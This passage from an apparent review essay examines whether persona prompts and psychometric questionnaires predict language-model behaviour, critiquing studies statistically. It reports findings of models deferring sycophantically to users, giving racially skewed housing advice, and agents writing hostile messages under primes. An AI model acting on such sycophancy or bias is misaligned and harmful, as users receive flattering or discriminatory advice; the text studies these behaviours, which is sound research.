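The neutral paraphrase changed the content of the prime as well as its tone. A candid person who prefers efficiency to diplomacy isn't necessarily selfish or distrustful, and both traits are directly relevant to whether to accept a price. The paraphrase also dropped the repeated "very". Part of the difference in behaviour between the primes may therefore arise because the paraphrase describes a weaker or narrower trait. A questionnaire score for each prime would help show whether they lowered agreeableness equally.

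Keluskar and colleagues also found that all four models communicated similarly under the loaded adjectives. Questions, disagreements and suggestions made up 93–95% of what the coding agents did in their messages, and acknowledgements made up the rest. Under the neutral paraphrase, their share ranged from 44% to 89% across the three models reported. The researchers take the similarity under the loaded prime as a sign that the models were reacting to hostile words. But a share can't exceed 100%, so any strong prime would tend to make the models look alike on this measure.

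The contrast is clearer for disagreement, which made up about half of the communication by Claude, GPT-4o and Grok-3 under the loaded adjectives. Under the paraphrase, GPT-4o and Grok-3 produced essentially none, even though the prompt called them sceptical of consensus. If they had treated every phrase as an order, they should have disagreed at least sometimes.

Hostile language didn't coincide with poor results. Under the loaded prime, Claude's coding agents wrote hostile messages in 43% of segments, including one that called a teammate an "incompetent fool", but still completed as many milestones as before. GPT-4o's coding agents wrote no hostile messages, but its research teams completed two-thirds fewer milestones.

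Keluskar and colleagues also tested low conscientiousness and low openness on the coding task. Those prompts use disapproving adjectives too, but neither made the agents quarrel. Neither changed milestones significantly, although DeepSeek's averages, 6.8 and 5.7, were lower than under low agreeableness. So if loaded wording explains the quarrelling, it is the wording about hostility towards other people, not unflattering wording in general.

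### Neutral words with large effects

A neutrally worded prime can also have a large effect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, primed low agreeableness with a single sentence describing the model as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". The sentence contains nothing hostile and is close to the paraphrase that Keluskar and colleagues used.

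Bose gave the sentence to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, before several classic psychology experiments. When the prompt named Asch's conformity experiment, the model went along with a wrong majority 83% of the time without the sentence and never with it. In another task, a colleague asked the model for a burdensome favour. The model almost never agreed when given the sentence, and always agreed when given a different one about warmth and group harmony, whether or not the colleague had first done it a favour.

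Bose treats these as effects of an instruction, not of a trait, because the sentence nearly names the outcome. That is convincing for conformity, since a model that is comfortable disagreeing has been given permission to disagree. It is less obvious for framing. People usually prefer a sure option when a problem is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when it is described in terms of losses. The effect is

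framing effect = P(sure option | gains) − P(sure option | losses)

On the textbook version of the problem, this was 0.62 without a persona and −0.32 with the disagreeable sentence, although the sentence has nothing to do with gambling.

The reversal on the textbook problem occurred only when the prompt said that this was a framing experiment. Without that label, the effect was close to zero with or without the sentence. The model may have been disagreeing with the result the experimenter expected. If so, an instruction can affect choices it doesn't mention, and an unexpected effect on a new task isn't proof of a disposition.

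Bose's results also show an effect of having any persona at all. Asked to divide points between two groups, the unprimed model refused 24% of the time when the prompt named the study and the groups had realistic names. The agreeable sentence reduced refusals to 2.5% and the disagreeable one to 1.9%. A researcher who compared only the disagreeable prime with an empty prompt might attribute the drop to low agreeableness, even though the agreeable prime caused a similar one.

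### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Other experiments have found that effects survive rewording, but most changed only the prompt's style. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero et al., 2025) compared high and low conscientiousness while varying the prompt's tone, the order of its adjectives and its closing instructions. Averaged over these versions, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was 80% for high conscientiousness and 67% for low. When challenged, models changed their answer 29% of the time under high conscientiousness and 76% under low.

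These effects don't depend on a single phrasing. But the low prime included "irresponsible", "negligent" and "careless", which aren't neutral words even in a poetic or academic tone. The prompt also told the model to respond in a way that matched the description. A careless respondent might give wrong answers, so the result is as consistent with the model following an implied instruction as with it having a disposition.

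The same limit applies to *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), which simulated emotions spreading through a crowd. Neurotic agents rated four emotional cues 0.20 to 0.40 lower on a pleasantness scale than stable agents. Rewriting the personality text in a plain or formal style changed the ratings by no more than 0.06, while removing the text reduced the difference between the agents to less than 0.01. The text therefore caused the difference, and its formality had little effect, but both rewrites still described somebody as neurotic or stable.

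In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), eight models judged emotional situations under high and low versions of each Big Five trait. The low versions changed the judgments in 45% of comparisons with the neutral prompt, and the high versions did so in 21%. The low versions could have had more effect because the low ends of most traits have more negative names. It could also be that models are already agreeable and conscientious, which leaves little room for the high versions to have an effect.

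Neuroticism helps to separate these possibilities, because its undesirable end is the high one. The high and low versions changed almost the same share of ratings, 49% and 47%. If unflattering names explained the whole difference, the high version should have changed far more. But neuroticism is also the trait most closely tied to emotion, so either end might have an unusually large effect in this task.

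Keluskar and colleagues report a similar imbalance, with large effects of low agreeableness and almost none of high agreeableness. Their bargaining results don't fit that summary well, because high agreeableness raised the rate of deals from 37% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 60% for Claude. Hostile wording can't have caused those increases, although the word "cooperative" may have worked as an instruction.

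### Rules of conduct and descriptions of character

A researcher can test the instruction explanation by writing the same persona twice, once as orders and once as a description of character. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) did this in a simulated hospital department, where seven agents discussed 20 published cases in which wear in the neck had compressed the spinal cord. The researchers generated the statements presenting each case and its risks once, then replayed them word for word in every run. They changed only the prompts of the chair, who made the decision, and the deputy.

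Each persona had a rule version and a trait version. The autocratic chair's rules were to decide quickly, reject objections briskly and keep the plan short. The avoidant chair's rules were to magnify risks, shift responsibility to the family and prefer not to operate. In the trait versions, the autocratic chair had a strong need for closure and self-esteem that depended on being right, while the avoidant chair was anxious and afraid of blame. The researchers barred words such as "surgery", "test", "delay" and "family" from the trait versions.

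| Chair | Operate now, rules | Operate now, traits alone |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

Without a persona, the chair chose to operate now in 57% of runs. The trait versions therefore kept 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant effect. The consultative persona, an open and collegial chair, made no significant difference in either form. Nearly all the decisions still included surgery eventually, so the personas mainly changed its timing.

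The trait versions contained no medical instructions, so these results are among the best evidence for a disposition. But the traits did not produce everything they described.

| Behaviour and chair | No persona | Rules | Traits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests ordered per run, avoidant | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Tests ordered per run, autocratic | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Warning signs left unaddressed, autocratic | 50% | 72% | 50% |
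| Plan includes a fallback, autocratic | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Deputy's objections per run, autocratic | 3.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Family involved in deciding, avoidant | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

The trait text described the autocratic chair as tending to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view, but the chair addressed as many warning signs as before. The text described the avoidant chair as "drawn to spreading that weight across as many people as possible", but this chair seldom turned to the family and addressed slightly fewer colleagues by name than the chair without a persona.

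Bai and colleagues note that ignoring warnings, dropping the fallback and handing the decision to the family would each break a norm of clinical practice, and suggest that training models to behave well may have suppressed these behaviours. The same model did all three when its rules described them, so the training had not made them impossible. The prompt had to name these actions, because describing a character was not enough to produce them.

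Obedience to the rules doesn't fully explain the results in the rules version either. Under the avoidant rules, the chair was supposed to prefer treatment without surgery, but it chose that in only 3% of runs and usually ordered more tests. The autocratic chair also didn't treat its rules as an order to operate in every case. Its runs disagreed only on the three cases in which the chair without a persona never operated, which looks more like a lower threshold for surgery.

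The trait versions still contain hints about how to act. The avoidant chair "tend[s] to freeze" when a situation demands a bold decision, and operating immediately is the bold decision here. The deputy received a matching description of the chair, so the effects come from the pair, not the chair alone. Rewording the rules made little difference to the main result. On ten of the cases, the autocratic effect went from 37 points with the original rules to 50 with the new ones, and the avoidant effect went from −57 to −50.

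### When the story changes

A disposition should carry over from one setting to another, even if it takes a different form in each. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with three text games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. Each game had four stages and six locations, and the agent could read documents, talk to characters, test things or move. The study covered ten personas and three models over 1,890 sessions.

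The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. GPT-4o, for example, spent 29% of its actions talking in the medical story and 6% in the computer story. The difference in the number of characters, seven in the medical story and five in the computer story, is too small to account for the gap. GPT-4o's medical sessions with more talking tended to be less successful, so the extra talking was not simply good strategy.

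These ratios depend on which stories and personas the researchers chose. Three medical stories and ten more extreme personas would have produced a very different comparison. The personas also described learning styles, such as preferring conversation or hands-on work, rather than Big Five traits. Within a single story, the personas explained up to 64% of the variance.

What rarely survived was a recognisable persona. A classifier that had learned to identify the ten personas in one story identified them correctly 10.4% of the time in another, when guessing would give 10%. Wang and colleagues measured how well each persona carried over with

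consistency = (r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃) / 3

where each r is the correlation between the persona's behaviour in two of the stories. They used 16 measures of behaviour and first removed each story's own average. A consistency of 1 means that the persona departs from the average in the same way everywhere, and 0 means that nothing carries over.

Wang and colleagues attribute the personas that did carry over to behavioural anchors, which are features of a persona, often concrete action words, that shift behaviour in the same direction across tasks. For example, "prefers learning through conversation" describes a specific action, talking, whereas an interest in the big picture doesn't correspond to any particular action. The number of anchors explained 65% of the variance in consistency, but the researchers counted anchors from the same behavioural data that they used to calculate consistency, which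 weakens this evidence. A simple count of action words in the prompts did not significantly predict which personas would carry over.

### Removing the action words

A better test came from rewriting two personas for GPT-4o. When the sociable persona's preference for "conversation and discussion" was reworded as valuing "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", the persona's consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

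The percentage makes the result look more certain than it is. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.04 to 0.38, or from about a fifth of the original consistency to more than all of it. The original consistency of 0.22 is also not clearly above chance, because 5% of the results exceeded 0.33 when Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels at random. Removing the action words would have been a more informative test in Llama 3.1 70B, where the same persona had a consistency of 0.80.

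The rewrite is also obscure, so a model might talk less either because the prompt contains no action word or because "dialogic sense-making" doesn't clearly convey that somebody likes to talk. A plain sentence such as "You value other people's perspectives" would separate these possibilities better. Even with the obscure wording, GPT-4o talked more than the average persona in all three stories. The excess fell from 0.64 to 0.20 standard deviations on average, so about a third of it remained.

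For a persona that tries to cover every source of information, the rewrite reduced consistency from 0.86 to 0.37, a 57% drop. But in the paper's main results, this persona has a consistency of about zero in the same model. Until somebody explains that discrepancy, the 57% drop is weak evidence.

Wang and colleagues also tried direct orders, telling GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions reading, talking or testing. The orders increased the target action in eight of nine combinations of order and story, but the share of actions that followed a given order varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. Since even explicit orders carry over imperfectly from one story to another, a persona's failure to carry over is not strong evidence that it works differently from an order.

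### What a clean test needs

The hostile-word explanation fits GPT-4o's research results best, but it can't explain the effects of neutral primes in bargaining or of character descriptions in the hospital. The instruction explanation fits the conformity result and the hospital behaviours that appeared only under rules. More tentatively, it also fits the loss of consistency without action words. A disposition is the most natural explanation for the timing of surgery under traits alone, and may also explain the research losses that Grok-3 and DeepSeek still showed under neutral wording.

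A better experiment would start with several neutral paraphrases, since any one of them may be unusual. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three wordings of the same demographic description with four designs of simulated participant. For DeepSeek V3.2 in one study, scores varied by 13.3 points across the wordings and 24.4 points across the designs. A difference between two traits is therefore weak evidence of a trait effect unless it is clearly larger than the difference between paraphrases of the same trait.

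The experimenter would also need to check that the paraphrases are neutral. Okada and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate 98 statements for social desirability on a nine-point scale, to build a questionnaire that pairs equally desirable statements. The same procedure would work for the adjectives in a prime. The experimenter could then use a questionnaire to confirm that the neutral and loaded versions change the trait score by similar amounts.

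Three control prompts would test the other explanations. One would directly order each action the prime might suggest, such as bargaining hard or refusing a deal. Another would give the model a name but no personality, to measure the effect of having any persona. A third would apply the hostile adjectives to an absent stranger.

The tasks also need to differ, and the explanations should predict opposite choices in at least one of them, as they nearly did in the obedience experiment. Other tasks should measure things the trait isn't expected to change, because a prime may have side effects. The risk primes, for example, changed the foraging agents' fitted learning rates.

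Researchers can also remove the trait words from the prompt. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) describes a design that finds a trait's internal representation by comparing high-trait and low-trait responses to the same situations. The design then uses that representation to steer the model in new situations and broader social tasks. The high-trait and low-trait responses would have to be equally polite, or the steering might only reproduce a hostile tone.

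In an invented example, a model offers 45 of 100 coins without a prime, 20 under loaded low-agreeableness adjectives, an average of 33 under several neutral paraphrases, and 41 when the hostile adjectives describe a stranger. If the effects add up, the presence of hostile words accounts for 4 coins of the 25-coin drop, the neutral description of the trait for 12, and applying loaded words to the model itself for 9. If a direct order to bargain hard also produces an offer of 33, the neutral prime might only be working as an indirect order. But if the neutral prime also made the model less willing to help a stranger, and the order did not, a disposition would be the better explanation.

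## Do questionnaire scores predict what a model does?

Questionnaire scores have so far predicted very little about what unprimed models do. Researchers have compared the scores with games, advice, reference letters and records of agents at work, and most of the correlations are weak, inconsistent or negative. But several of these comparisons could easily have missed a real link.

### Traits and tasks within one model

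Before testing primes, Han and colleagues asked whether a model's unprimed scores predicted its behaviour. They gave the same 12 models the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire. They then measured risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy, overconfidence and the consistency of the models' confidence ratings, with 27 runs per condition. For each model and task, they fitted a regression of this form:

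behaviour = baseline + β₁ × trait₁ + … + β₆ × trait₆ + temperature effect + prompt effect + noise

The six traits are the Big Five and self-regulation. Han and colleagues compared the sign of each β with the direction psychologists have found in people. People with more self-regulation tend to stereotype less, for example, so a negative β for that pair counted as agreement.

About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in humans, where chance would give 50%. Han and colleagues also calculated agreement for each trait, task and model. Across traits, it ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored between 43% and 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64% and GPT-4o 68%, but their confidence intervals included 50%. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, at 82%.

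The breakdowns by trait, task and model count the sign of every β, significant or not, which pulls their percentages towards 50%. If 24% of the associations were real and all matched the human direction, and the rest had random signs, only 62% would match overall. The 52% figure doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the models' associations differ from people's.

### Human-like or predictive?

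Agreement with human directions shows whether a model resembles people, but a model's scores can predict its behaviour even without that agreement. Han and colleagues would count it as disagreement if a model reliably became less sycophantic as its agreeableness score rose. A developer who knew about the pattern could still use the score to forecast sycophancy.

But the reversed association would have to be stable across models to be useful for prediction. If agreeableness went with more sycophancy in half the models and less in the other half, the score couldn't be used to predict a new model's sycophancy without first measuring its behaviour. An average agreement rate near 50% is consistent with this, but also with associations that are the same in every model and often differ from those in people. A better test would compare the sign of each trait's association with each task across models,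 without reference to people.

The share of significant results is also ambiguous. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of associations would be significant if none were real, so 24% seems to be evidence that some scores predicted behaviour. But the regressions estimated the effects of prompt and temperature from only three of each, so the 24% may include more false positives than the threshold implies.

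A more basic problem is that a model's trait scores had little reason to vary across 27 runs under neutral prompts. When scores cover a narrow range, a correlation shrinks according to

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation over the full range, r′ is the correlation over the narrow range, and u is the standard deviation in the narrow range divided by the standard deviation in the full range. If r is 0.30 and u is 0.2, then r′ is 0.06. Detecting a correlation that small with 80% probability would take about 2,000 runs.

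The regression makes this worse by removing the effects of temperature and prompt, which leaves mostly random variation between runs. If the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations, a chance high answer in one can't influence the other, so there may be almost nothing left to predict. A weak result within one model is therefore poor evidence of whether scores can distinguish an agreeable model from a disagreeable one.

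### Situations written from the questionnaire

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They also wrote their behavioural test from the questionnaire itself. This addressed another weakness of the earlier design, whose card game was only loosely connected to its questionnaire about self-regulation.

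They began with 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped those that an adviser could not act on, such as "I sweat when anxious", and turned the other 155 into statements about advice. For example, a statement about imagining yourself in the place of someone who has upset you became a recommendation to do so. A language model then wrote 16 situational judgement tests for each statement. Each test describes a user's dilemma and two possible actions, one consistent with the statement and one opposed to it.

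Three people checked each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed that it was a real dilemma and that the two actions pointed in opposite directions. This removed about 8% of the scenarios and left 2,262. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers gave them 100 scenarios paired with the wrong statements. The checkers rejected 87, and the other 13 happened to fit their new statements. Ten more people then chose the preferable action in each scenario.

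Each model answered every scenario 20 times in its own words. Each reply had to recommend one action in no more than two sentences. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the recommended action, and its answers matched the researchers' own in all 100 cases they checked.

In one scenario, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten annotators preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. Taubenfeld and colleagues limited their main comparison with self-reports to scenarios in which fewer than 70% of annotators agreed, which excluded this one, because a model can endorse a general rule and still recognise an obvious exception.

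All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Across the four traits, a model's self-report score also poorly predicted how its behaviour ranked against that of other models. Taubenfeld and colleagues then tested whether each model acted more in line with the statements it endorsed more strongly. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits the trend was negative. They interpret this as a lack of predictive power rather than a stable reversal.

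Matching the statements closely to the scenarios answers part of the objection to Han and colleagues. Both concern the same kind of behaviour, such as recommending thinking before acting, so the gap between them can't be explained by comparing a broad trait with an unrelated game. Each model's answers can also vary much more across 155 statements than across 27 repeats of one questionnaire.

However, the impulsiveness result is less striking than it first appears. A rating of 4 out of 7 and a 50% rate of impulsive advice are the midpoints of different scales, and a midpoint score on one doesn't imply a midpoint score on the other. In the scenarios used for this comparison, between 30% and 70% of annotators also preferred the impulsive action. Many of them might likewise say that people should think before acting. The study reports no questionnaire scores for the annotators, so it can't show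 whether people would be more consistent than models.

The ranking result is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the midpoints. But the models mostly agreed with each other, even though the scenarios were chosen to divide people. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models and found that, on average, at least 83% favoured the same action even when people were evenly split. If models mostly give the same advice, questionnaire scores have few differences to predict.

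### Sexism, racism and moral advice

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then compared the scores with what the models wrote for users in tasks closer to real use.

In the sexism task, the models wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. The researchers counted words associated with gender stereotypes, such as "leader" and "warm". In the racism task, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who said they were white or Black. The score was the difference in economic opportunity between the neighbourhoods recommended to each group, based on measures such as income and unemployment. In the morality task, the models advised on 227 dilemmas about care,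 fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as they do in people. Models with higher racism scores tended to have higher sexism scores (r = 0.47). Support for authority was positively correlated with the belief that women need men's protection (r = 0.43), and concern for fairness was negatively correlated with hostility towards women (r = −0.37).

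For sexism and racism, questionnaire scores correlated negatively with behaviour, so models that looked less biased on the questionnaire tended to look more biased in their reference letters and housing advice. For the five moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. Jung and colleagues suggest that questions such as whether women are too easily offended trigger behaviour learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. The rating scale may also contribute, since people seldom ask chatbots to answer on one.

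Model size may be a simpler explanation for the negative correlation for racism. A model can favour white users with better neighbourhoods only if it can distinguish better neighbourhoods from worse ones. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had a gap of 0.01, while Qwen 2.5 had a gap of 0.86 in its 7B version and 3.21 in its 72B version. If larger models are also better at giving acceptable answers to questions about race, size alone could produce the negative correlation. The larger models' advice would still be harmful, but comparing models of similar size would show whether the questionnaire itself is misleading.

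The sexism measure has a flaw that affects every model. Its published list of stereotypically female ("communal") words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about Kelly therefore gets a point for each use of "her work", while a letter about Joseph gets none for "his work".

Suppose two 400-word letters are identical except for the name and pronouns. Each contains ten other communal words, five uses of "him" or "her" as an object, and ten uses of "his" or "her" as a possessive. Joseph's letter has 15 communal words and Kelly's has 25, so the odds ratio is

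(25/375) / (15/385) = 1.71

The measure averages this ratio with those of four other categories, which would all be 1 here, giving 1.14. Any score above 1 indicates stereotyping. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, and some of the difference between them may reflect only how often they used a pronoun instead of a name.

The behavioural comparison also had a small sample of 16 models, after Jung and colleagues had to exclude one for not following instructions. At that sample size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.50 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation of 0.47 between racism and sexism scores has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.77, so the links among questionnaires are not well established either.

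Some of the scores were too unreliable to predict much, because they depended on the order of the answer options. When the researchers reversed that order, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer on only 19% of the sexism statements, and Gemma 3 1B did so on none of the racism statements.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Models from the same family share much of their training, so this sample provides less evidence than 244 unrelated people would, but it is still a large improvement on a sample of 16.

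### What users notice

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, designed 500 GPT-4o chatbots with different personalities and had 500 people talk to them and rate their traits. The chatbots' self-report scores correlated with users' ratings at 0.58 for agreeableness, but only at 0.20 to 0.33 for the other four traits. The self-report scores had almost no relationship with how users rated the experience.

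The prompts deliberately gave the chatbots different personalities, so this design avoids the narrow range of the single-model regressions. The correlations should therefore be higher than among unprimed models, but four of the five were modest.

Unreliable ratings may explain part of the shortfall. There were as many users as chatbots, so presumably one person rated each chatbot after one conversation. If such ratings had a reliability of 0.4 and the questionnaire scores had a reliability of 0.9, the expected correlation between them would be at most 0.6. The correlation for agreeableness would then be close to the limit, but those for the other traits would still be well below it. A conversation about a practical task may also give a chatbot little chance to show that it is neurotic or imaginative.

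Different questionnaires agreed with one another at about 0.85, much better than any of them agreed with users.

### Traits taken from behaviour

If questionnaires predict behaviour poorly, researchers could start with behaviour and look for traits in it. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, did this with public records of AI agents writing software, using tools, doing research and talking to customers. They collected 345,667 records and analysed a balanced sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task.

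A language model labelled what each agent was doing at each step, such as planning or analysing a result. From these labels, the researchers calculated 211 features, including how often each action occurred, whether it came early or late, and which actions followed it. They used word-counting software to measure another 107 features of the agents' language, such as their use of pronouns and positive words.

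Many of these features depend on the task or on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The researchers therefore estimated

feature = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + noise

and subtracted the task and harness effects. They then kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

- *Stability.* They split each model's runs on a task in half and correlated the averages of the two halves. After a correction for the smaller samples, the correlation had to be at least 0.7.
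- *Consistency.* Models that scored high on one kind of task had to tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- *Discrimination.* At least 10% of the remaining variance had to lie between models and not between runs of the same model.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three. The researchers then grouped the features by factor analysis, keeping a factor only if it explained more variance than factors from random data usually do. Two factors summarised the actions and four summarised the language.

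| Factor | What a high-scoring agent does | Correlation with task success | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step and plans again after checking results | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has observed before acting | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | −0.31 | −0.68 |
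| Energetic | Narrates its checks, with remarks such as "Great, I can see" | −0.20 | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never" and "always" | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the models that planned the most. GPT-5.1 planned the least, and tended to plan once at the start, if at all, and then run long batches of commands.

Planfulness is the only factor that correlated with greater success, and Zhao, Gao and colleagues conclude that it directly helps. The correlation doesn't establish this, because newer models are more planful and probably also more capable for other reasons. The success figures are also raw averages that don't adjust for the difficulty of each model's tasks. Prompting one model to plan more or less often would be a better test.

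The researchers also gave models the BFI and compared the scores with the six factors. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Conscientiousness correlated at 0.12 with planfulness, and extraversion at 0.07 with the energetic factor. Agreeableness correlated at −0.20 with the responsible factor, although a positive correlation was expected.

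The reported p-values imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores. With that many models, unrelated measures would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.10 by chance, almost the same as the observed average of 0.11. The individual results are less conclusive. The 95% interval for conscientiousness and planfulness runs from about −0.13 to 0.35, which includes the 0.30 cited for people. For agreeableness, the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.05, so a correlation as large as the one in people is unlikely.

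The names of the factors make the mismatch look larger than it is. "Responsible" measures polite and collaborative wording, which an agent can use without being cooperative. "Energetic" largely measures how much an agent narrates its work. Low correlations with questionnaire traits arise partly because the factors and the traits measure different things, a problem that the scenarios of Taubenfeld and colleagues largely avoid.

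Low correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour may be due as much to poor measurement of traits as to poor measurement of behaviour. Meyer and colleagues found that most of the differences among unprimed models' scores come from a general tendency to agree or disagree. If only 15% of the variation in BFI scores here reflected the intended trait, a true correlation of 0.30 between that trait and behaviour would appear as about 0.12, even with perfect measures of behaviour.

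The behavioural factors avoid that problem because they don't rely on a model's descriptions of itself. The researchers also discarded features that didn't carry over between tasks, so the factors generalise to some extent by construction. When they repeated the analysis leaving out each kind of task in turn, the absolutist factor was the least stable. A more demanding test would use a model's factor scores from 11 kinds of task to predict its behaviour in the twelfth, and compare that prediction with one based on its questionnaire scores.

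## Does a more specific questionnaire or a shared conversation improve prediction?

A questionnaire about the exact task predicts a model's behaviour better than the Big Five does, but mainly when the model does the task in the same conversation. In a new conversation, most of the link between its answers and its behaviour disappears. Even within one conversation, the link is weak evidence of a disposition, because answering the questionnaire can change how the model then behaves.

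The earlier null results could reflect a real lack of coherence, but they could also have arisen because researchers mostly used broad questionnaires, or because they mostly gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues varied both the specificity of the questionnaire and whether it shared a conversation with the task, in 11 models including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same four kinds of task as Han and colleagues: the card task, the sycophancy test, the honesty test and the word-association test of bias.

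### Asking about the behaviour itself

The more specific questionnaire comes from the psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior. In this theory, people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel (the subjective norm) and their belief that they can carry it out (perceived behavioural control). Ajzen argued that a questionnaire predicts a behaviour best when its statements match that behaviour in target, action, context and time.

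One statement for the card task is "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently in the Columbia Card Task", followed by a reference to the next 20 rounds. The closest statements in the Big Five questionnaire are less direct and come from the neuroticism scale, such as "I see myself as someone who worries a lot".

In people, specific intentions predict behaviour fairly well. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.47, and *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, a meta-analysis, found 0.45 for food choices. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* (Hagger and Hamilton, 2025) reports that the link is stronger when less time passes between the questionnaire and the behaviour. Individual studies also support Ajzen's claim that matching the statements to the behaviour improves prediction, though no meta-analysis had tested it.

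Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, which asked about different policies.

| Task | One version asks about | The other asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Card task | A loss-averse strategy | A gain-seeking strategy |
| Sycophancy | Independent judgement | Deferring to the user when uncertain |
| Honesty | Calibrated confidence | Keeping confidence stable |
| Bias | Unbiased categorisation | Fast, intuitive categorisation |

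Every model answered both versions under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, giving about 54 observations per task. The behaviour score measured how well the model's choices matched the policy in the questionnaire. Turning over many cards therefore raised the score after the gain-seeking version and lowered it after the loss-averse one. The researchers correlated ratings with behaviour scores within each model. They never told the models to act consistently with their questionnaire answers.

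### Results in one conversation

When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.25, or 0.40 without the bias test. The correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.67 in the honesty test. The correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.47 in the sycophancy test and 0.22 in the card task. The bias test had a correlation of −0.59.

Correlations varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75 across the tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53 and scored −0.73 in the honesty test.

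The Big Five showed essentially no relation to behaviour. Of 88 correlations, 3 were significant, when chance alone would produce about 4, and only 1 of the 3 had the expected sign. But the pooled estimates don't quite rule out a link as strong as the one in people. For agreeableness and sycophancy, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.21.

### Results in separate conversations

In the separate-session condition, the model started the task with no record of its questionnaire answers. The table compares the two conditions and shows how strongly self-reports and behaviour in one correlated with those in the other.

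| Task | Link to behaviour, same session | Link to behaviour, separate sessions | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The stability figures help explain why the link disappeared for sycophancy. The models described themselves much the same way in both conditions, but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was removed. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave way to the user after answering the questionnaire, but gave way on roughly 75–100% of dilemmas without it.

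Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average correlation across the four tasks. Haiku's average fell from 0.75 to 0.65, while Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. A model with a low average can still have a strong correlation on a single task. Qwen3 235B's average fell from 0.72 to −0.14, yet its separate-session correlation for honesty was 0.95.

The surviving link for honesty also depends on a few models. Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven others had 0.15 or less. The researchers averaged correlations after the usual transformation,

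z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which gives extreme values more influence. A correlation of 0.97 becomes 2.09, while 0.15 stays at 0.15. A pooled regression, which doesn't stretch high values in this way, gave a standardised slope of 0.34 for the same data. So the questionnaire was an excellent guide to honesty in three models and a poor one in most of the rest.

### A common cause or priming

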